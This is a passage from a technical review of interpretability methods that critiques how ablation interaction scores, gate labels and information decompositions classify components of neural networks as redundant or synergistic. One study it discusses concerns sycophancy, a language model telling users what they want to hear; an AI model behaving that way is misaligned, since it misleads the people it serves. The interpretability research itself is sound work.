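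The combined circuits were also more complete. On IOI and two other tasks, removing a combined circuit from the model damaged performance more than removing a circuit with the same number of edges found by noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. With 1,000 edges on IOI, two combined circuits differed by about 90 fewer edges than two noising circuits did when the search used a learned mask, 22 fewer when it removed edges one by one, and 5 fewer when it used gradients. But the combined circuits generally reproduced the model's behaviour no better than noising circuits did, and Chen, Yang and colleagues describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

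AND gates mostly combine inputs from different known groups of IOI heads, such as S-inhibition heads and induction heads feeding a name mover, while OR gates mostly combine inputs from the same group, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. A component's role can depend on which receiver one considers. The procedure finds that AND gates join duplicate token and previous token heads where they feed an induction head, but when Aghilar and colleagues ablated whole heads, a duplicate token head and an induction head looked redundant. Both can be true if the duplicate token head feeds the induction head and also sends S-inhibition heads the same information as the induction head does.

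The gate counts are less trustworthy. Removing edges one by one gave nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while a learned mask gave mostly ADDER edges. The counts also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. The noising circuit contains the AND and ADDER edges, and the denoising circuit contains the OR and ADDER edges. If the denoising circuit is too small, it omits some ADDER edges, which the procedure then labels AND. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore make the two circuits about the same size, but exactly equal sizes would force the numbers of AND and OR edges to be equal, even if they differ in the network.

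### What the three gates leave out

Chen, Yang and colleagues state that any circuit can be represented as a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates. If inputs are only on or off, this cannot be right unless some inputs can count negatively, because turning on an input never lowers the output of any of these gates. An exclusive-or gate with one input on turns off when the other input comes on. If the corrupted prompt flips both inputs, then corrupting or restoring either one alone changes the output, so both edges appear in both circuits and are labelled ADDER. Removing both edges would reveal the mistake, because the output would return to its original value.

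Inhibition causes a different error. Suppose B responds to A1 unless A2 blocks it, and both inputs are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. Noising A2 or denoising A1 turns B on, while noising A1 or denoising A2 changes nothing. The procedure labels the edge from A2 as AND and the edge from A1 as OR, although both belong to the same mechanism.

Noising and denoising searches can both miss a gate that needs any two of three inputs. Noising one input leaves two working, so the gate still works, and denoising one input restores only one of the two it needs. A search that removes edges one by one would still find part of the gate, because the other two inputs become essential once the first is gone, but a method that scores each edge separately would find none of it.

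A simple chain gets the label ADDER because an ADDER gate can, by definition, have a single input, and both noising and denoising detect each link. The label is correct for each connection but does not show that ablating one link makes the next useless. Measuring J between the two components would show this.

The labels also depend on which prompt counts as clean. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which reuses the three gates, assumes that their inputs all start on. If the inputs to an AND gate are instead off in the clean run and on in the corrupted run, noising one input leaves the output off, while denoising one turns it off, so the procedure labels the gate OR. *CLUE* (2025), a method for making a model forget selected knowledge, merges ADDER gates into the other two categories. It treats them as OR gates in the circuit for knowledge to be forgotten, so that every input must be removed,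 and as AND gates in the circuit for knowledge to be kept, so that every input must stay.

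## Why the sign of an interaction does not settle the role

In the seven-part network, J is positive for the redundant pair and negative for the synergistic pair. Researchers who infer a pair's role from the sign of J disagree about which sign indicates which role.

### Opposite names for the same result

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied a group of heads that help a model continue repeated sequences. Ablating the whole group did far more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating its five main heads alone and the remaining heads alone. The paper calls such an excess "the signature of redundancy". *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), which examines medical language models, calls the same kind of excess "coupling" and uses "redundancy" for the opposite result. In one of its models, AlphaMed-8B, ablating attention heads and selected MLP units together did about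 24% less damage than the sum of their separate effects, which the paper takes as evidence that they overlap.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which studies a model that classifies sprays of particles from collisions, also labels a joint effect below the sum of the individual effects as redundancy. Kendiukhov (2026) does the same in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*.

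When two components are both needed for one signal, ablating them together does less damage than the sum of their separate effects, because either ablation alone destroys that signal. The label "redundant" has some intuitive appeal here because the damage overlaps, but when components are backup copies of each other, the joint effect is larger than the sum.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), concludes that six attention heads compensate for each other because ablating them together had only 17–24% of the summed effect of ablating each alone. But if a later computation needed all six heads and each had the same effect when ablated alone, ablating all six would have no more effect than ablating one. The joint effect would then be one sixth of the sum, or about 17%.

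### Removing parts and adding them

Some of the disagreement comes from the direction of the experiment. Let v(S) again be the score when only the components in S work. In a network of two components,

c({1}) = v(12) − v(2), c({2}) = v(12) − v(1), c({1,2}) = v(12) − v(∅).

Substituting these into the definition of J gives

J(1,2) = −[v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅)].

The expression in brackets is the interaction computed by adding parts to an empty system. It measures how much the pair contributes beyond what each part contributes alone. Both calculations use the same four scores, so here they differ only in sign. Researchers who add parts get a positive number for synergy.

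In a network with more than two components, calculating the interaction by ablating and by adding uses different scores, because the first keeps every other component working and the second keeps every other component ablated. Suppose a network scores 3 points if at least two of its three components work, and 0 otherwise. Ablating component 1 or 2 alone loses no points and ablating both loses 3, so J = +3. Adding 1 or 2 alone to an empty network gains no points and adding both gains 3, so the interaction by adding is also +3, where the two-part formula would predict −3. Either component 1 or 2 is enough while component 3 works, but both are required once it is ablated. Subtracting J from the sign-reversed result of adding gives the sum of all the higher-order terms that include the pair, in this case the single term −6.

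Aghilar and colleagues take the extremes over all such contexts, so their method would give this pair 3 for synergy and 3 for redundancy. Shamail and McWhite (2025), in *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, mix the contexts instead. They add input features to a predictor in random order and record how much each one reduces the error. Their L-score approaches +1 (redundancy) if only the earlier member of a pair helps, and −1 (synergy) if a feature helps only when its partner is already present. When the target was the product of three features, every pair scored about −0.7, although adding only two of the three to an empty predictor would not reduce the error.

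In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' paper, a backup has a positive J with the component it backs up but a negative INT with the rest of the model. The partner matters as well as the sign. For example, the backup head L10H10 has an INT of −0.37, which suggests that something else compensates for it, yet it hardly interacts with the name movers.

The table translates the main conventions. For a pair, an effect above the sum means a positive J.

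| Source | Quantity | Name for effects above the sum | Name for effects below the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaszewski | J | redundancy | complementarity, synergy |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues, between components | J | backup | serial dependency |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues, component and rest of model | −J | backup | context-specific mechanism |
| Aghilar and colleagues | extremes of −J over contexts | redundancy | synergy |
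| Shamail and McWhite | L-score, same sign as J | redundancy | synergy |
| *The Communication Map of a Transformer* | joint effect against sum | redundancy | none given |
| *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* | J | coupling | redundancy |
| *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* | J | super-additivity | redundancy |
| *Gotta Catch them all* | joint effect divided by sum | dependency | compensation |
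| Kendiukhov | joint effect divided by sum | synergy | redundancy |

Some disagreements remain after the signs are translated. J is negative between induction heads and S-inhibition heads in both IOI studies. Aghilar and colleagues call these pairs the strongest synergy in the circuit, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues call them a serial dependency.

### Components that do harm

The usual reading of J also assumes that both components help. Ablating the negative name mover L10H7 raises the logit difference by 1.25, but by only 0.62 if the S-inhibition head L8H6 has already been ablated. J is therefore −0.62 − (−1.25) = +0.63. This is the sign expected of a backup, even though L10H7's harmful effect depends on L8H6. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a positive J for all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover.

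J can also be negative because one group of components becomes harmful when another is removed. The same researchers found that ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit contribute 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but once it is ablated they push the model towards the wrong name. Ablating them as well recovers 1.08, whereas in an AND gate the second ablation would change nothing. J between the two groups is −2.52.

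Something similar probably happens in the particle classifier. Ablating two heads in its first layer together lowered the score by 0.732, while the drops from ablating each one alone add up to 2.244. At least one of the heads must therefore lower the score by 1.122 or more when ablated alone, so once that head is gone, ablating the other raises the score. Heads that covered for each other would have a positive J, and this pair's J is negative, although *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* cites the similarity of the two heads as further evidence of redundancy.

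### "Redundancy" in a model of single cells

Kendiukhov's study relies most heavily on the sign of the interaction. It examines Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on records of gene activity in about 100 million cells. Kendiukhov described each layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites them as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time (here 32 of 4,608). The experiment used eight triplets of features, each drawn from layers 0, 5 and 11. In seven of the triplets, all three features related to a single biological process, such as cell division.

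For each triplet, Kendiukhov set every combination of the three features to zero in 200 cells and measured the response of features in layer 17, the last layer. The unit was Cohen's d, the average change divided by a standard deviation. The ratio

R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

compares the joint effect with the sum. A value below 1 counts as subadditive and a value above 1 as superadditive.

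| Result | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | 4,703 | 94.1% |
| Additive | 290 | 5.8% |
| Superadditive | 7 | 0.14% |

The average ratio was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for same-process triplets. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy increases as more features are ablated, and that the model has no logic gates that require several of these features at once.

The second conclusion does not follow. If a layer-17 feature needed all three members of a triplet, ablating any one would have the same effect as ablating all three, and R would be 1/3. Kendiukhov's method would classify this gate as subadditive, so any number of the 4,703 instances could be gates. Three perfect copies would have single effects of zero and a large joint effect, so the method would classify them as superadditive. The result is therefore better evidence against backup copies than against gates.

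A serial dependence is likely in at least some triplets, because their members sit in different layers. In a companion study of the same model, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov ablated a DNA-damage feature in layer 0 and found that a DNA-damage feature in layer 5 fell sharply (d = −3.84). Ablating the layer-5 feature lowered a cell-division feature in layer 17 (d = −2.66). These three features came from a different set of autoencoders but, like the members of the triplets, they sit in different layers. About 80% of the significant effects in that study were decreases, from which Kendiukhov inferred that the features carry necessary rather than redundant information.

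Two further interventions would separate the possible roles of an earlier feature A and a later feature B:

| Relation | Restore A alone after ablating both | Ablate A while holding B at its intact value |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap: either one can supply the signal | most of the effect returns | little or no loss |
| Serial dependence: A acts only through B | nothing returns | no loss |
| Synergy: the target needs both directly | nothing returns | full loss |

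The existing data contain part of the first test. Once two features of a triplet were ablated, ablating the third made little difference, with medians between 0.006 and 0.184. If the three features were copies of one another, ablating the third would have had the largest effect. The second test would also check a claim in the companion study, where ablating the layer-0 feature also lowered the layer-17 feature (d = −2.30). Kendiukhov describes this as a connection that skips layer 5, but the layer-5 feature was free to change, so some or all of the effect may have passed through it.

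Many of these features may not interact at all. R uses absolute values, so effects of opposite sign look subadditive even when they simply add. For example, effects of +1, +1 and −1 add to +1, but their absolute values add to 3, so R is 1/3.

Cohen's d can produce the same result. Suppose two features each lower a target by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across cells, and their effects are independent and add. Ablating both lowers the target by 2, but the standard deviation rises to about 1.41, so d is 1.41 instead of 2. The ratio is 0.71 for two such features and 0.58 for three, close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59. This assumes that the divisor is the standard deviation of the changes. The companion study's methods suggest that it is, since the variance of the changes is accumulated from cell to cell, but the study also calls the divisor "pooled", which could mean something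 else. Reporting the signed average changes without dividing them would settle the matter.

### How the measure creates an interaction

Even with clean data, the choice of score can create an interaction or reverse its sign. Suppose two parts each add 2 to a logit z, and the model converts the logit to a probability by p = 1/(1 + e^−z). In logits the single effects are 2 and 2 and the joint effect is 4, so J = 0. In probability, the result depends on where the intact model starts:

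| Intact logit | Each single effect on p | Joint effect on p | J in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.48 | +0.28 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.48 | −0.28 |

When the logit is 4, the probability is close to 1, so removing one part barely lowers it and the parts look redundant. When the logit is 0, removing one part takes the probability most of the way to 0, so the parts look synergistic. The average interaction over many inputs mixes these cases, so its sign depends partly on how confident the model was.

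Accuracy has a floor at chance level. If a two-way classifier is 90% accurate and each of two unrelated ablations reduces it to guessing, each ablation alone lowers accuracy by 40 points. Both together also lower it by 40, so J = −40. The autoencoder features in Geneformer also have a floor, because a feature outside the 32 strongest is set to zero and further ablation cannot lower it.

Measures that square the change create interactions without any ceiling or floor. Tomaszewski measures an ablation by the squared change in the output probability, averaged over inputs and divided by a constant. If two ablations change the probability by a and b, and the changes add, then

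J ∝ (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab.

Before the division, two changes of 0.1 give +0.02 if they are in the same direction and −0.02 if they are in opposite directions. Tomaszewski associates the positive sign with redundancy and the negative sign with synergy. Over many inputs, J depends on the average of ab, which is near zero only if the two changes are unrelated.

KL divergence also grows roughly with the square of the change in the output when that change is small. *Gotta Catch them all* found that ablating ten heads together had 1.27–1.48 times the sum of their individual effects for two kinds of sycophancy, and interpreted this as a sign of dependencies between heads. Because of the squaring, ten heads that push the output in partly similar directions could produce the same excess even if their changes to the output simply add.

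### Which scale to use

Geneticists have argued about this for over a century under the name of epistasis, or interaction between mutations. In the early 1900s William Bateson used "epistatic" for a gene that masks the effect of another. In 1918 R. A. Fisher used a similar word for any departure from additive effects, so whether two mutations interact depended on the scale of measurement. Suppose two mutations each reduce an organism's growth to 0.8 of normal. If the losses add, the double mutant should grow at 0.60, and if they multiply, at 0.64. A double mutant that grows at 0.62 does better than the additive prediction and worse than the multiplicative one, so the sign of the epistasis depends on which prediction is used. In 2008 Mani, Roth and colleagues compared four definitions then in use and showed that the choice could change biological conclusions, including those about the advantages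 of sexual reproduction.

The names are reversed in genetics too. Geneticists often call an interaction synergistic when a double mutant does worse than expected, and a common cause is two parallel pathways that back each other up. When a double mutant does better than expected, they often suspect that both genes act in one pathway, because once the first mutation has disabled the pathway, the second does no further damage. By that reasoning, Geneformer's subadditive features, most of them chosen from a single biological process, look more like steps in a pathway than like copies of one another.

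One response is to measure interactions on a scale where effects add. Mutations in a protein often have roughly additive effects on its stability, but the fraction of protein that folds correctly follows an S-shaped curve as stability changes, like the curve from logits to probabilities. Some geneticists therefore fit the curve first and count only what it leaves unexplained as specific interaction. The case for an additive scale is at least as good in transformers, because heads add their outputs to the residual stream and the logits are a nearly linear readout of it. An additive scale also lets researchers predict the effects of untested combinations.

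Rescaling the score can remove almost any interaction. If each of two ablations does some harm whether or not the other has been made, some increasing rescaling makes J exactly zero. A researcher who picks the scale after seeing the results can therefore hide a real dependence, so the choice of scale needs a reason that is independent of the pair under study.

Behaviour seems to be what matters for pruning, or for predicting how a system copes with damage. A classifier that still answers correctly after losing either of two parts has a real safety margin, even if their contributions merely add. Behaviour is a less convincing guide to what the parts do, since the two parts in the logit example do exactly the same thing at 4 and at 0. Logits are therefore the better default for assigning roles in a language model, and reporting the effect on probability or accuracy beside them shows how much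 the behaviour depends on each part.

Some signs do not depend on the choice of scale. If ablating a component has no effect in one state and does harm in another, no increasing rescaling can make the two effects equal. The same holds if the effect reverses direction, which geneticists call sign epistasis. J therefore stays positive for R1 and R2 and negative for S1 and S2 on every such scale. Among the IOI heads, L11H2 meets this condition on average scores, because it lowers the logit difference when the name movers are intact and raises it when they are ablated. Even a sign that holds on every such scale does not distinguish an AND gate from a chain.

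## Redundant and synergistic information

In information theory, redundancy and synergy also describe the information that several variables provide about another variable. Researchers can measure them from observations alone, without ablation. In 2010 Williams and Beer proposed partial information decomposition, which splits the information that a set of sources provides about a target into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. Researchers have since applied it to the components of neural networks, and some have adapted it to the effects of interventions.

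The unit of information is the bit, the uncertainty about one toss of a fair coin. The uncertainty (entropy) of a variable Y is H(Y) = −Σ p·log₂ p, summed over the probabilities p of its possible values. The mutual information I(X;Y) is how much knowing X reduces that uncertainty on average.

### Three equations for four unknowns

For two sources, the decomposition has a redundant part R, which either source provides, unique parts U₁ and U₂, which only one source provides, and a synergistic part S, which only the two together provide:

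I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

The table applies these equations to sources that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The two sources are independent except in the first row.

| Target Y | Bits from X₁ | Bits from X₂ | Bits from both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of X₁, with X₂ always equal to X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | R = 1 |
| Copy of X₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | U₁ = 1 |
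| X₁ exclusive-or X₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | S = 1 |
| X₁ AND X₂ | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | undetermined |

If no part can be negative, the equations settle the first three cases but not the AND gate. Its output is 1 a quarter of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.811 bits. If one input is 0, the output is certain, and if it is 1, one bit of uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is half a bit, so each input alone provides 0.311 bits. Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives S − R = 0.189. The equations fix only this difference, so R could be anything from 0 to 0.311 and S anything from 0.189 to 0.5.

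Choosing a value requires a definition of redundancy, and there are many. The simplest takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the two inputs each give alone, which makes R = 0.311 and S = 0.5 for the AND gate, with no unique information. Williams and Beer's original measure takes the minimum separately for each value of the target, and here it gives the same result. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) applies a different measure to the gate, defining synergy as the most that someone could disclose about the output without revealing anything about either input separately. The best such disclosure is whether the inputs differ, which gives 0.311 bits about the output. With S = 0.311, the equations give R = 0.123 and unique information of 0.189 bits for each input.

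The minimum rule also gives an odd result when the target records two independent coin tosses. Each toss provides a different bit, so both bits should be unique, but the rule gives one redundant bit and one synergistic bit. Riedl and Rosas note that the requirements behind some rival definitions are incompatible, so no definition is best for every purpose.

With more sources, information can also be redundant between groups, for example when X₁ and X₂ together provide the same information as X₃ alone. Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, counts 4 terms for two variables, 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five. The number grows faster than exponentially, so a full decomposition is infeasible for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit.

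### Information that a network does not use

A component can carry information that the rest of the network never uses. If D in the seven-part network receives the same inputs as T, the two have the same output and their information is entirely redundant. Yet ablating T lowers performance by a point, while ablating D has no effect. Observing their outputs cannot show which of them the network uses.

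Informational synergy can also appear where components do not interact. Suppose two components independently output 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the network adds their outputs. J is 0 on every input. The sum has 1.5 bits of entropy, and each component alone provides 0.5 bits of information about it, so S − R = 0.5 bits. The synergy is therefore at least 0.5 bits in any non-negative decomposition.

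Amjad and colleagues measured how much each neuron's output revealed about the class of an image and compared this with the effect of ablating the neuron. In their digit classifiers, ablating the least informative neurons first did more harm than ablating neurons at random. Most of the least informative neurons were in the first layer. Each reveals little about the class, but the second layer needs them to build more specific features. When the researchers ranked neurons within one layer at a time, the more informative ones generally mattered more, at least in networks with the ReLU activation function. Even then, the amount of information a neuron carries is a poor guide to whether it is redundant. In one 500-neuron layer, the researchers had to ablate about 250 neurons before classification failed completely, although 100 of them were enough for full accuracy.

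Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán (2024), in *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components*, nevertheless use observations to measure causality, which they define as the information that past values provide about future ones. They argue that interventions are costly, can disturb the system, and are sometimes impossible, as with the stock market in 2008. Their method gave results consistent with the known dependencies in all 17 of their test cases. Jansma objects that observations alone do not determine what an intervention would do, and also criticises the method for leaving out redundancy between groups of variables. For four variables, the method has 26 terms instead of 166, but they must still add up to the total, so some must mix different contributions.

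The practical case for relying on observation is weak in neural networks, because an experimenter can overwrite any component.

### Decomposing the effects of interventions

Jansma keeps the structure of partial information decomposition but replaces information with causal power. The causal power M(A) of a set of variables A is the largest change in the average outcome that an experimenter can produce by setting them. For two variables,

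R = the smaller of M(1) and M(2),

S = M(1,2) − the larger of M(1) and M(2),

and each unique part is what remains of M(1) or M(2) after subtracting R.

Suppose each input to an AND gate is 1 with probability p. Switching one input from 0 to 1 raises the average output from 0 to p, and switching both raises it from 0 to 1, so R = p and S = 1 − p. For an OR gate, R = 1 − p and S = p. An exclusive-or gate is purely synergistic at p = ½ but purely redundant when the inputs are always 0 or always 1, because flipping either one then always flips the output.

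This use of "redundant" is easily confused with the ablation-based one. Jansma calls causal power redundant when either variable alone can *change* the outcome, whereas in the ablation sense, components are redundant when either alone can *maintain* it. The table applies Jansma's formulas to the two pairs in the seven-part network, for different usual states of the other component in the pair.

| Pair | Partner working | Partner working half the time | Partner ablated |
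|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | S = 2 | R = 1, S = 1 | R = 2 |
| S1 and S2 | R = 3 | R = 1.5, S = 1.5 | S = 3 |

In the intact network, the labels "redundant" and "synergistic" are the reverse of the roles defined by ablation. They match those roles only when a component's partner is usually absent. Results from this method should therefore be reported with a description of what the other components were doing.

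To test the method on a language model, Jansma decomposed the effects of words instead of components. In a sentiment classifier, "not" and "bad" had strong positive synergy when added to openings such as "this movie is", while "horribly" and "bad" shared a negative effect. Intervening does not reduce the number of terms, and Jansma puts the practical limit at about five variables. Beyond that, the terms also become hard to interpret.

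### Three-way exclusive-or and signed pair scores

Aghilar and colleagues avoid the long list of terms by giving each component three numbers. They first argue that one signed number per pair cannot do the job, using the earlier odd-or-even task with three random bits. Let v(K) be the average output when the bits in K keep their values and random bits replace the others. Then v(K) is ½ unless K contains all three bits, so for any pair

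v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅) = ½ − ½ − ½ + ½ = 0.

Measures that isolate the pure pair term therefore do not detect the synergy. Other measures, such as the Shapley interaction index, average a pair's interaction over different states of the remaining components. The interaction is 0 without the third bit and Y − ½ with it, where Y is the correct output. The average is +¼ when Y is 1 and −¼ when Y is 0, although the three bits work together in the same way in both cases.

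The theorem is narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. Aghilar and colleagues describe it as an exact failure in this one example, not a universal impossibility, though they expect the same problem wherever all of the interaction involves groups of three or more. A measure that also includes three-way terms would detect the synergy. The Shapley interaction index changes sign because the score is the output itself. If the score were the reduction in squared error, which they use for their own method, the index would be +¼ for every pair on every input.

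Their alternative measures how much a component reduces the error when it joins different sets of working components. Let π be its gain when it works alone. Then

U = smallest gain,

R = π − smallest gain,

S = largest gain − π.

The three numbers add up to the largest gain. In the three-bit example, the expected squared error is ½ until all three bits are present and then falls to 0, so each bit has U = 0, R = 0 and S = ½. If we use gains in score instead of reductions in error, the seven-part network has these profiles:

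| Component | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| R1 or R2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| S1 or S2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| T | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This separates the redundant pair from the synergistic one, which neither single effects nor Shapley values can do reliably. D still looks neutral.

The profile misses the redundancy in the earlier network that scores 3 points when at least two of its three components work. Each component adds nothing alone, 3 points with one partner and nothing with both partners, so its profile is U = 0, R = 0 and S = 3. This makes each component look purely synergistic, although the intact network can lose any one of them without harm. The formula can register redundancy only if a component's gain falls below what it adds alone. The profile also doesn't identify a component's partners, since the bits of a two-way exclusive-or have the same profile as those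 of a three-way one.

Aghilar and colleagues tested the method on networks trained on eight input features with known roles. Across five runs, the correlation with the true roles averaged 0.98 for U and 0.85 for S, but only 0.19 for R, with wide variation. The figure for R appears only in the appendix. It may be low because a network can learn to rely mainly on one of two redundant inputs, so that little of the redundancy in the data is present in the network.

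### Ten heads from the IOI circuit

Aghilar and colleagues also computed these profiles for the ten IOI heads that they tested in all 1,024 combinations, using mean ablation and five samples of 30 sentences. They call each combination a coalition, which the appendix defines as the set of heads that keep working. So π is the gain from restoring one head while the other nine stay ablated, not the effect of ablating that head alone. The earlier pair scores do not depend on this definition, because they compare the same four states either way.

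The values below are in units of the logit difference.

| Head | Group | π | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| L7H3 | S-inhibition | 0.222 | 0.135 | 0.087 | 0.430 |
| L7H9 | S-inhibition | 0.457 | 0.366 | 0.091 | 0.673 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
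| L8H10 | S-inhibition | 0.422 | 0.274 | 0.148 | 0.848 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.320 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 0.796 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 |

Nine of the ten heads have a larger S than R, so their best contribution depends on other heads in the set. The paper highlights L10H0, L9H9 and L4H11 as heads that ordinary one-at-a-time patching would miss. Restoring each head alone does miss them, but noising a single head can detect L4H11. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* measured a noising effect of 0.451 for that head, close to its largest gain here (0.441).

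L9H6 has by far the highest R, but almost all of it comes from the negative U. In some combination of working heads, restoring L9H6 lowers the logit difference by 1.214, and that harm raises R whether or not another head does the same job. Aghilar and colleagues link the negative value to backup behaviour, although L9H6 is one of the three original name movers. In a larger analysis of 26 heads, the two negative name movers have the highest values of R (3.07 and 2.70). A head can therefore have a high R because its effect changes direction, even if no other head duplicates it.

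The paper also says that redundancy dominates in pairs within the same group, but its averages for the ten heads contradict this. Pairs of S-inhibition heads average 0.200 for synergy and 0.039 for redundancy, and pairs of name movers also score higher on synergy. In the 26-head analysis, redundancy is slightly higher for both groups, so the balance depends on which heads the experiment includes.

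### A "synergistic core" in language models

Partial information decomposition can cover whole models if researchers restrict it to pairs. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) did this for models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and found that interactions were relatively synergistic in the middle layers and relatively redundant in the early and late layers. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

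For each of 60 prompts, the researchers had a model generate 100 tokens and recorded the length of each attention head's output vector at each step. In the DeepSeek model, they used experts instead of heads; experts are blocks of units that the model activates selectively. For every pair of heads, they then measured how much information the two current lengths carried about the next two. Their synergy score counts information that only the pair together carries, both now and at the next step, and their redundancy score counts information that each head carries at both steps. They averaged each head's scores over all its partners, ranked the heads on both scores and subtracted one rank from the other.

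This decomposition measures information about the heads' own later activity, not about the correct answer to the prompt. The length of a vector also does not capture its direction, so a head that writes "Mary" and then "John" with equal strength would appear unchanged. Because the final score is a difference in ranks, some heads in every model will rank as the most synergistic, however little synergy there is.

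Ablating heads in order of synergy rank changed the models' predictions more than ablating them in random order. Adding noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads also lowered accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, more than adding it to random heads or the most redundant ones. In a small mathematics model, reinforcement learning worked best when it updated only the more synergistic half of the heads, while the choice of heads made no significant difference in supervised training.

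These results show that the selected heads matter as a group, but not that the heads depend on one another. Ablating several heads that each made a large independent contribution would also do a lot of damage. The random heads came from the whole model, so the difference may arise because the middle layers are more sensitive to damage, whatever the synergy of their heads. The weak effect of disturbing the "redundant" heads is also hard to interpret. If they were backups for one another, disabling all of them should do serious harm. They may instead have backups elsewhere, or carry information that the model hardly uses.

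Riedl and Rosas describe the core as causally necessary for tasks that require integration, which goes further than their own guidelines support. They warn that observed synergy is not the same as synergy under intervention, and that joint behaviour among many parts does not prove a joint mechanism. They also point out that results depend on the choice of parts, target, timescale and redundancy measure, and that limited data tends to inflate synergy. It is unclear which redundancy measure the core paper used, because it gives Williams and Beer's original formula while Riedl and Rosas report that it used the minimum rule. A more direct test would compare the joint effect of ablating several high-synergy heads with the sum of their individual effects, and repeat the comparison for low-synergy heads from the same layers.

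## Why synergy is hard to find, and methods that search for it

Synergistic components should be easy to notice. In the seven-part network, S1 has a single effect of 3, which puts it near the top of any ranking by single ablation, while R1 is at the bottom with 0. It is harder to recognise that S1 needs a partner and to identify that partner. Tomaszewski, for instance, failed to recover the synergistic pairs in a 24-component test network. Several obstacles, some much more serious than others, could explain such failures.

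### Looking like a critical component

If ablating S1 lowers performance by 3 points, the network's need for S1 seems to explain the result, and the measurement gives no reason to test further. Adding up the single-ablation effects also gives little warning of synergy, because synergy makes the total too high and redundancy makes it too low. In the seven-part network, these two errors nearly cancel, and the total is 11 instead of 10.

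This explains why researchers overlook synergy, but it does not explain why a deliberate search should fail. If both components in a synergistic pair have large effects when ablated alone, a search only needs to test pairs of components that single ablation has already identified. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit form 325 pairs, compared with 10,296 for all 144 heads in the model.

Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, use a shortcut of this kind on the inputs of models that combine, for example, text and images. They rank words and image patches by a gradient-based importance score, keep the top fraction of each, and estimate interactions only between the remaining words and patches. Masking the highest-ranked pairs lowered performance more than masking random pairs, but this doesn't show which interactions the shortlist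 missed.

The shortcut fails when something hides one member's effect. If S1 had a perfect backup, ablating S1 alone would have no effect, so the shortlist would omit it, even though ablating S2 would still cause a 3-point drop. In GPT-2 small, the name mover L9H6 ranks 142nd of 144 heads by individual effect, so a shortlist would omit it too.

Chains also produce negative J, and they are common in networks whose layers run one after another. Each pair that a search for negative J finds therefore needs another test, such as freezing the later component.

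### Similar activations

Redundant components often have similar activations, so a search for them can start by comparing activations. In GPT-2 small, the heads that fire together with the name movers are mostly their backups. Synergistic components may have unrelated activations, just as the two input bits of an exclusive-or gate can be completely independent.

Shamail and McWhite compared several measures on two artificial data sets. In the synergistic one, the target was X₁³·X₂, with X₁ and X₂ independent. In the redundant one, the target was X₁, and X₂ was a noisy copy of X₁³. Correlation and mutual information identified the redundant pair but not the synergistic one, while a Shapley-based interaction score did the reverse. Because they chose to make the synergistic features independent, the result illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

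In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast without designing their method to produce it. They looked for groups of training images that jointly affected how a classifier labelled a test image. The redundant groups contained very similar images, while synergistic groups could combine images from different classes.

The lack of a cue makes synergy harder to find, but similarity, the cue for redundancy, is also a poor guide to the sign of J. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* tested all 15 pairs of the six heads in its circuit. The pair with the most negative J (−1.51) had very similar outputs, so assuming that similar heads are backups would have wrongly predicted a positive J. Another pair of heads that share a layer had a J of −1.50, while pairs with one head in the first layer and one in the second were roughly independent.

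### Counting and rarity

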